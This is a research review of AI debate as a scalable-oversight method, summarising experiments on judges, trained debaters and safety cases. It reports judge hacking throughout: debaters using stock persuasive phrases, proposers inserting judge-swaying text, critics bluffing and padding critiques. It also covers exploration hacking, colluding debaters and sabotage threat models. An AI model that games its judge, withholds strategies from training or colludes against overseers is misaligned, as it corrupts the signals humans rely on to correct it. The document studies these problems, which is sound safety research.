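Elasky and colleagues studied a few fixed pairings, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how debate changes as judges and debaters become more capable, using 13 models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o. Debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Two of these, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, have no passage to hide from the judge. For the other two, QuALITY and BoolQ, the judge couldn't read the passage.

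Each model received one Elo rating as a judge, which rose when it chose correctly, and another as a debater, which rose when judges chose wrongly. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. More capable models were better judges on every dataset except BoolQ, where the trend was mostly flat. Debater ratings hardly changed with capability on any dataset.

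More capable debaters therefore didn't mislead judges more often, but they didn't help them either, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Engels and colleagues expected a flat line because the two debaters oppose each other, so improvements on both sides may cancel out. Having opposing debaters could also explain why a better judge made a clear difference here but hardly changed the debate scores in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. There, a judge could do well by adopting the critic's honest opinion, whereas here the judge has to work out which debater to believe.

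Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps that each work 72% of the time works only 52% of the time. The estimated success rate with debate was 51.7% for a total gap of 400 Arena points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about 91% of the time. The estimates for the three other oversight games they studied, including one about finding sabotage hidden in code, were between 9% and 14%.

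Debate's lead over those games means little, because a judge guessing at random would be right in half of all debates, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The 51.7% is barely better than chance. It is also an extrapolation, since the weakest and strongest models in the debates were only 274 points apart.

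## Training models to win debates about hidden stories

Training debaters tests whether they become more useful to a judge as they learn to win. It is a harder test than best-of-N selection because training changes what a model writes. Two teams trained debaters on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported no clear link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found a small link.

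### Training debater and judge together

Radhakrishnan started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 for both roles. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so this time each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. It could still try to answer points that an opponent was likely to make. For each question, training went as follows:

1. The model wrote one argument for each answer.
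2. The judge read both and gave each answer a score.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded the argument for the higher-scoring answer by the difference between the scores, and penalised the other argument by the same amount.
4. On some questions, the judge also learned to predict the correct answer from the two arguments.

Only the judge's training used the correct answers. In initial runs, the judge had no such training, and the debater found a stock phrase that persuaded it. When defending a wrong answer, the debater would begin by conceding that the correct one might look right "at first glance". This stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too.

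The table gives accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training. The judge in the third column saw the question and the two answers but no arguments, and had practised on the same training questions.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

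The judge that saw no arguments didn't improve, so the 4.6-point gain in the second column probably didn't come from learning to guess from the wording of the answers. Each figure in that column averages over debaters from every stage of training, so the gain comes from a better judge and doesn't show whether better debaters helped. The gain is also small for 500 questions. The difference between two separate samples of that size would have a margin of error of about five points either way, though reusing the same questions narrows it.

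The debaters' Elo ratings, which measure how well they win debates, rose with training and rose further when Anthropic added best-of-N selection. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought that training had taught it to find better evidence. But when a debater faced an equally strong copy of itself, the judge's accuracy showed no strong tendency to rise with the debater's rating. Radhakrishnan attributed this to the limits of the models. When one debater was stronger, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side that debater argued, although the fully trained judge was less affected.

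Radhakrishnan planned to test debate without an answer key for the judge by training the judge on some tasks, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new kind of task. The experiment did not include a new kind of task, because the held-out questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

### A judge that knows how sure to be

Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge first and kept it fixed while training the debaters. The debaters used a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, adapted to read long texts. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable model whose only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

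Without extra training, GPT-4 Turbo was a poor source of rewards. It was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though they were right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues add that the judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the judge on 1,611 transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, each labelled with a human judge's verdict and confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, so the judge was learning to imitate people rather than to give the correct answers. They then measured the judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the percentages it wrote down.

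### Learning from the judge's confidence

The debater first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches through supervised fine-tuning. Human debaters wrote about a fifth of these speeches, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rest with best-of-32 selection. The consultant learned to imitate a similar number of consultants' speeches.

The next stage of training used a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To produce the pairs, the model debated a copy of itself. For one side of the debate, it wrote two versions of the opening speech and then two versions of the second speech for each opening, which gave the judge four finished debates to score.

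Suppose the judge's confidence in that side's answer is 70% and 50% in the two debates that began with X, and 50% and 30% in the two that began with Y. X scores the average of its two debates, 0.6, and Y scores 0.4. The second speeches give two more pairs, each scored by the debate it ended. The loss compares two quantities:

target preference for X = σ(7 × (score of X − score of Y))

model's preference for X = σ(0.5 × (change in log-probability of X − change in log-probability of Y))

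Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the changes are relative to the model before DPO. The loss is smallest when the two preferences match. In the example, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The model reaches it when the ratio of X's probability to Y's is about 16 times what it was before DPO. A small extra term favors raising the absolute probability of the better speech.

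Ordinary DPO would record only that X beat Y, not by how much. In trials, two other ways of using the judge's confidence produced debaters that won 67% and 71% of their debates against one trained with ordinary DPO, and the version above narrowly beat both. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of training, adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions each time. Training rewarded the model for persuading the judge, whether the answer it defended was right or wrong.

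### Win rates and accuracy

Based on their Elo ratings, the debater trained only to imitate would win 31% of its debates against an average opponent from the various stages of training, while the fully trained debater would win 67%. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the imitation-only one. The judge believed consultants 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time after it.

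On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only learned to imitate. Accuracy did not improve in this way with consultants. Arnesen and colleagues report p < 0.000001 for the gain in debate, but a test using one verdict per question at the start and end of training couldn't produce a p-value that small. Four points is about 17 questions, and even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, the p-value would be about 1 in 65,000. The test must have used more verdicts, perhaps from intermediate stages of training, and repeated verdicts on the same questions aren't fully independent. With one verdict per question, and a fifth of the verdicts differing between the two debaters, the margin of error would be about four points. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

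The next table averages accuracy over all stages of training. To sort the questions by difficulty, Arnesen and colleagues had the debater answer them before DPO training, and it was right 66% of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Questions the debater got right | Questions the debater got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
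| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were right more often after a debate than the debater was when it answered alone (66%). But the debater had not been trained to answer questions, so that figure may understate how well it could answer them from the story. Better debaters also made judges more accurate on both the easier and the harder questions. An improvement on only the easier ones would have given more reason to doubt that debate can help with hard problems.

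### How little the rebuttals added

Debate beats consultancy by nine points. Hearing a case for each answer and averaging the verdicts accounts for four of those points, and reading both cases together accounts for another three. The remaining two come from the differences between debate and double consultancy, including rebuttal.

Even those two points may not come from rebuttal, because the speeches in double consultancy came from a model trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of rebuttal from that of training by training more models for one-turn debates, which look exactly like double consultancies to the judge. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From the halfway point on, the judge was more accurate with every debater than with any consultant, and the difference was significant except against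 the final consultant. Since the format was the same, the difference must come from what the models had learned. Judges were also equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates, which suggests that the second speeches contributed very little.

A published debate between two copies of the fully trained model shows what the rebuttals were like. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space to colonise planets as missionaries or to make money. One quotes a character who looks forward to having "all the babies we want", and the other quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. In the second round, each accuses the other, in almost the same words, of misinterpreting its quotation, and restates its own case. Neither gives the judge much help in choosing between the readings.

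The experiment doesn't show whether the debaters couldn't rebut well or the judge couldn't use good rebuttals. An 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to find the flaw in an argument. But Elasky and colleagues also saw no benefit from later speeches with much stronger models. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters with reinforcement learning in 2026, found that an extra rebuttal helped only after they had weakened the judge. Arnesen and colleagues' gain is therefore evidence for training against an opponent, but hardly for refutation, which the 2018 proposal relied on.

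In the one-turn experiments, judge accuracy also tended to rise with the consultant's skill, in both ordinary and ensembled consultancy. This trend was noisy and not significant (p > 0.15), so it may be chance. But the trend for debaters being significant doesn't establish that the two trends differ, and training without an opponent may still teach a model some of what helps the judge.

### What the models learned to write

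The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before DPO. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the amounts varied so much that this drop was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. It learned to quote this way even though the judge was told to trust nothing a consultant wrote except verified quotations.

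Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent discourages such habits. An unsupported assertion looks worse next to a speech full of evidence, so a debater that relies on assertions loses. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has no other speech to compare with its assertions.

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to argue well or only to persuade their original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, by showing their speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Across stages of training, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The lower correlation fits the idea that the consultant was learning quirks of its own judge. However, the consultants' win rates also covered a narrower range, which lets random variation lower the correlation more. The two judges also come from the same company and may favor similar arguments.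 Arnesen and colleagues didn't test whether people would find the trained debaters more persuasive.

The increase in quoting may explain most of the gain in accuracy. Khan and colleagues had found that a model judge does best with quotations alone, and Llama 3 8B had much room to improve at choosing them. Claude 2 may have had less, since the amount it quoted stayed roughly constant during Anthropic's training. This could explain why only one team saw accuracy rise with the debaters' skill, but the teams also used different judges and training methods.

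### Rewarding the right verdict instead

Experimenters who have an answer key can reward debaters for leading the judge to the correct answer instead of for winning. Reedi and colleagues compared the two goals in their experiments with evolved instructions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, accuracy dropped less from old questions to new ones when instructions were selected for winning than when they were selected for correct verdicts. The difference was up to 14 points.

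Most of these comparisons used only three, five or ten questions, so a single verdict could change accuracy by 10 to 33 percentage points. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, selecting for correct verdicts had a slight advantage. Instructions that do badly on old questions also have less accuracy to lose, so a small drop doesn't mean they are accurate. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

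## Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

The debaters in Arnesen and colleagues' study were assigned answers to defend, so they had no answers of their own to improve. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which a model wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems and was rewarded based on a weaker model's verdicts. The model trained with debate reached slightly higher accuracy than a model trained without it, and maintained that accuracy as training continued.

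### Measuring the trained model

Once training ends, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and throw away the critic, the judge and any later turns. Kenton and colleagues therefore care about the verdict only as a training reward. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may lie as long as the proposer's answers get better. A lying debater was a danger in the earlier experiments because the verdict was the final product.

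A model rewarded for a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. Developers face this problem whenever they use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human raters used in RLHF.

### Proposer, critic and frozen judge

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of them and kept the other half for validation. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both proposer and critic, with separate instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The accuracy of the model being trained started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

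In a debate, the judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. Both can reason privately before they write.

Training requires comparing several versions of the same turn. For each problem, the software picks one turn at random, has the model write several versions of it, and completes a debate from each. About half of the training therefore goes to solutions and half to critiques.

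Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution, a setup close to Roger's trained open consultancy. In the other, a program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This serves as a ceiling, since it shows roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

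| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution (baseline) | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | Holds |
| Answer key (ceiling) | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off |

The usual way to express debate's benefit is the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that it closes:

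share recovered = (debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

Expressing the gain as two points out of a possible five makes it easy to overstate. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the share anywhere from about 17% to 74%, and even that range is too narrow because the statistics treat the model's repeated attempts at each problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident for the same reason. In addition, only seven runs used a judge. Even if all four debate runs had peaked above all three baseline runs, that ordering would occur by chance once in 35 times.

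### Approval without accuracy

Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness of debate training more important than its higher peak accuracy. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

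MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose that early in training, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones. The MCC is 0.61. Later, 65 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 28 of the 35 incorrect ones. The approval rate has risen from 72% to 91%, while the share of correct solutions has fallen from 70% to 65% and the MCC has fallen to 0.28.

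The baseline followed this pattern. Its proposer learned to add text that swayed the judge without solving anything. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, the MCC stayed level for much longer, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the baseline proposer's worse behaviors.

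Part of the difference may come from slower training. Debate was unstable at the baseline's learning rate, so Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of that rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A baseline trained that slowly might also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three baseline runs can't show whether it would have, because they differed only in their random seeds. Slower training seems less likely to explain debate's higher peak.

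Tricks that work on a judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on the answer key, rewards became much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems. The gap was smaller when they trained with a judge, and this contrast grew when they repeated the comparison with a fifth of the data. They attribute it to the judge having much the same blind spots from one problem to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could worsen a model's behaviour on many others.

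### What the critic learned

The critic's standard instructions described it as an honest broker that should confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A critic with openly adversarial instructions came to behave the same way. Both changed because of the reward: conceding that a solution is right can only raise r, which lowers the critic's reward.

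Some of the late critiques were useful. The critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and these points convinced the judge. The critic also quibbled over the wording of problems, which sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

These results depend on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, the judge favoured length, and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

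A word limit is a crude remedy because it also stops the critic from properly explaining subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs help with. The three limits gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show how far above 150 words the method would keep working.

### Changes that did not help

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No critic, and the judge chooses the better of two solutions | Faster judge hacking than in the baseline |
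| No critic, and the proposer writes short numbered steps | Lower peak, then a faster decline |
| Debate in which a draw is possible | Similar to the baseline or worse |
| Debate against a critic that doesn't learn | Similar to the baseline or worse |
| Critic rewarded when the judge reaches the true verdict | Slow progress |

The last row comes from a separate test with a fixed proposer and a critic whose reward was partly based on the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. Elasky and colleagues had proposed that debate helps when the critic can classify solutions better than the judge. This result suggests that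 such a critic may still have trouble conveying the correct classification to the judge.

The task may have made persuasion harder. Only the final answer counted, so a judge who found a flaw in the reasoning might still have had to solve the problem from scratch, which debate is supposed to spare a weak judge from doing.

### Weaker judges and an added rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve many problems itself. Reward hacking began sooner in the baseline, and debate with a single critique was less robust than before. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer made up for much of the loss, and the proposer trained this way was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone. With the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary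 runs.

This is the best evidence that a reply can matter, since earlier experiments detected no effect from later speeches. However, the transcripts don't show the careful refutation that the theory of debate describes. Against the handicapped judge, the critic often bluffed about flaws that didn't exist, and the proposer answered in the same tone in its rebuttal. The judge did focus more on the mathematics when it had the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative positive sign and say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

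They also claim that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether this gap matters or only the quality of the judge. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems with various fixed judges and no critic. In one planned comparison, the 0.5-billion model faced a judge about six times its size, and the 1.5-billion model faced a better judge about five times its size. If a larger lead protected the judge, the first judge should have resisted hacking for at least as long as the second. Instead, after about 26 training steps, the first judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected, while the second took about 90 steps to reach that point.

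Across Wang's 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up being fooled less. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of judge quality from that of the gap between judge and model. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, and in the other it solved problems about as well, so Wang hardly tested the weaker judges that Kenton and colleagues had in mind. The clearest finding is that a bigger judge isn't enough protection, since even the best one ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. None of the pairings raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. When Wang used true answers as the reward instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so that model, at least, still had room to improve.

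### Better solutions from a worse judge

Debate training may work even if the judge's verdicts are not stable. In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with theirs, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose with debate and finished between the accuracies of a model trained only on the judge's approval and a model trained on true answers. Yet in four-turn debates, the verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly.

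The proposer could keep improving because even a harsh judge can accept correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. The critic's exaggerations lower the rewards for both kinds of solution, but do little harm to the proposer's training unless they eliminate the difference between the two.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Wells and colleagues showed only one run of each kind and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline. The methods also gave nearly the same accuracy when the judge was as strong as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments.

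In both experiments, a critic that earned no reward for honesty learned to attack correct solutions. Accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit but kept rising in the runs with the harsh critic. The two experiments used different problems, models, judges and training methods, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

### Adding a critic and optimising it

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, imitated them with best-of-N selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then read every exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

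Because the researchers had recorded all the exchanges, they could make either player stronger afterwards. Suppose solution X scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 against three critiques, and solution Y scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. X has the higher average score (0.67 against 0.63), but Y scores higher against the most damaging critique (0.6 against 0.3). The proposer's better submission is therefore X against an ordinary critic and Y against an optimised one. Whether choosing Y makes the proposer's answers more accurate depends on whether the critique that lowered X's score to 0.3 found a real error.

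The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet sometimes got right, drawn from programming, abstract grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. Without a critic, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On programming, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic countered this effect on programming and also improved results on proofs. Adding a rebuttal then improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on proofs.

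Optimising the critic made no clear difference on any of the three. It did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the stronger critiques contained an input on which the program really failed. It hurt on one question, because no critique contained a working counterexample and the most persuasive one was a bluff. Ten questions are too few to distinguish either effect from noise in the average. Arcadia Alignment says that its results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

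On programming and puzzles, the added turns beat a proposer given the same number of extra tokens for thinking, so more text doesn't explain their benefit. On proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate. A follow-up analysis by the group found that most of the improvement from the critic came from averaging a solution's scores over many critiques, which gives a much steadier score than a single critique does. Hardly any came from selecting the most damaging critiques, except on programming with a rebuttal.

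Other evidence favours critics that learn. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a fixed critic, and *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) found that critics trained alongside a generator worked better than fixed ones for factual text and code, although its method also relies on some verification of the outputs. These findings are compatible with those of Gould and colleagues, because selecting one solution out of 20 gives a proposer little chance to exploit a fixed critic. Over a long training run, the proposer can learn which errors that critic misses, and only a critic that also learns can respond. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimising the critic might start to help once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

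### A game of probabilities

All of these debates stop after two to four turns, so they don't split a problem into smaller and smaller disputes as the 2018 proposal intended. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol that does this and should also withstand obfuscated arguments. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats with that subclaim.

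The estimator never has to find a hidden flaw. For example, in Barnes and Christiano's recipe, exactly one of two claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 50% probability, and a prover who knows no more than the estimator gains nothing on average by choosing between them.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on QuALITY. The estimator's reward was −(y − p)², where p is its estimate for a subclaim and y is the subclaim's truth value (1 or 0), as judged by a larger model. The prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had advised updating the estimator more often than the prover, and Guan and Hou updated it five times as often.

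Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was near or below zero, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into something models can learn through this kind of training, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale.

Their evidence doesn't support the second part of that conclusion. The main models had 1 billion parameters, and the prover was updated at most 20 times in 100 iterations. In a published transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimator answers close to 50% throughout, even though it can read the story. Larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, did no better, but they also had few updates. Experiments with models that can't break down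 a claim sensibly don't show what the game would teach a more capable model. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and say that they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

### The premises of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind when they sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their case covers a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The danger is that it might sabotage research, for example by faking results.

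The argument has four main claims: (1) training has taught the model to play the debate game well; (2) playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time; (3) the error rate stays low during use because training continues; and (4) the agent can't do serious damage with the few errors that remain. Each claim depends on further premises, and the experiments in this section are relevant to only some of them.

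| Premise | Do these experiments bear on it? |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game close to perfectly | No. It needs a mathematical proof |
| Training gets close to the point where neither player could do better | Partly. Play settled down in Kenton and colleagues' runs but never got going in Guan and Hou's |
| The model doesn't hold back strategies to stop training from reinforcing them | Barely. Models told to give wrong answers stopped doing so, but they weren't resisting training |
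| Obfuscated arguments don't win | No |
| Small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome | No |
| Step-by-step argument can establish the truths that matter | Only for mathematics, code and puzzles |
| Judges, and models that stand in for them, make few systematic errors | Yes, and the results are mostly unfavourable |
| Continued training keeps errors low during use | Indirectly. Accuracy held steady through long training, on one kind of problem |
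| The setting is one where a few errors can't do great harm | No. It depends on how the system is used |

On the second premise, Kenton and colleagues had proposers and critics from different points in training play each other. Later proposers beat earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics beat earlier ones until about 25%. After that neither improved clearly, and strategies didn't cycle, with each new one losing to an old one, as one would expect near a stable point. This doesn't show that the point is the best available, which the safety case also requires. The critic also had a word limit, so any stable point is that of a restricted game.

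Researchers call the behaviour in the third premise exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues regard the lack of any guarantee against it as a major gap in their argument. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing for it when they instructed the proposer to give wrong final answers. The proposer's accuracy began much lower, but training restored it to about the usual peak, and by the end the proposer was ignoring the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, and a model could deliberately preserve a bad habit by never trying the alternative. Two misaligned debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives no accurate signal in that case, and hope to start training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

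Buhl and colleagues worry about a judge's systematic errors, since random ones should average out over training. Judge hacking means finding these systematic errors, and both proposers and critics found them in every judge they trained against for long enough. Those judges were all language models, whereas the safety case relies on human judgement or on a model that simulates it. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's mistakes more reliably than those of weaker models. Nobody has yet trained a model against human judges in a debate to see whether the judges' errors are as easy to find.

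Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Even if every premise held, the last of the four claims would work only if the error rate were low. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions, which is enough for sabotage that requires five but not 50. At its peak, the best debate-trained proposer still got a quarter of its problems wrong. Most of those mistakes were presumably unintentional, but the safety case counts any wrong answer as an error and assumes the worst about each one.

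## Claims on which judges already hold beliefs

Judges of debates about obscure fiction start with no opinion, so their final beliefs must come from the arguments. In real disputes, people arrive with opinions, some of them wrong, and tend to favour evidence that fits them (confirmation bias). A debate then has to correct the judges who are wrong without misleading those who are right. Two research groups measured both effects by asking people for a verdict before and after they heard the arguments.

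### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges by what they believed about COVID-19. From a survey of 650 Americans, they chose 34 who accepted mainstream science and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges had to say whether claims about the disease were true or false. Experts had checked the answers to all 121 claims against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which is true but may sound wrong to someone who believes masks work. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant, and the judge could ask questions. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o both factual sources and misinformation to cite, to imitate what people find online. The judges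 couldn't consult the sources themselves.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions, and the ten-point difference in final accuracy is significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues say that mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them more. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up choosing it in 71% of sessions, and sceptics in 53%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident chatbot. The test of whether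 the protocol's effect depended on belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

The judges' beliefs were also less closely related to the claims than the recruitment suggests. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right about 61% of the time and mainstream judges about 64%. Some claims had little connection to the survey questions. For example, a person can think masks are useless without caring whether men often develop more antibodies than women. The experiment is therefore better evidence about contested subjects in general than about whether debate can overcome a firm conviction.

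Rahman and colleagues' choice of judges may have favoured debate. All 68 people did consultancies first, and the researchers then kept 51 for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 also had the benefit of practice. Their first verdicts were only about two points more accurate than those in the consultancies, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful readers may get more out of an argument. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

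The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that appeared at the 2025 NeurIPS conference also covers claims about climate change.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have only weak opinions, such as nuclear fusion and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things. For each of ten topics, participants first picked one of two general statements. One pair said that humans have, or have not, managed to build aircraft that fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two specific statements that followed from the general ones:

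- In the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. (True)
- In the 1970s the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight, then concluded that it was not viable. (False)

In the debate that followed, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that you can't ban "something that doesn't functionally exist". No software checked either side's facts, and Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up.

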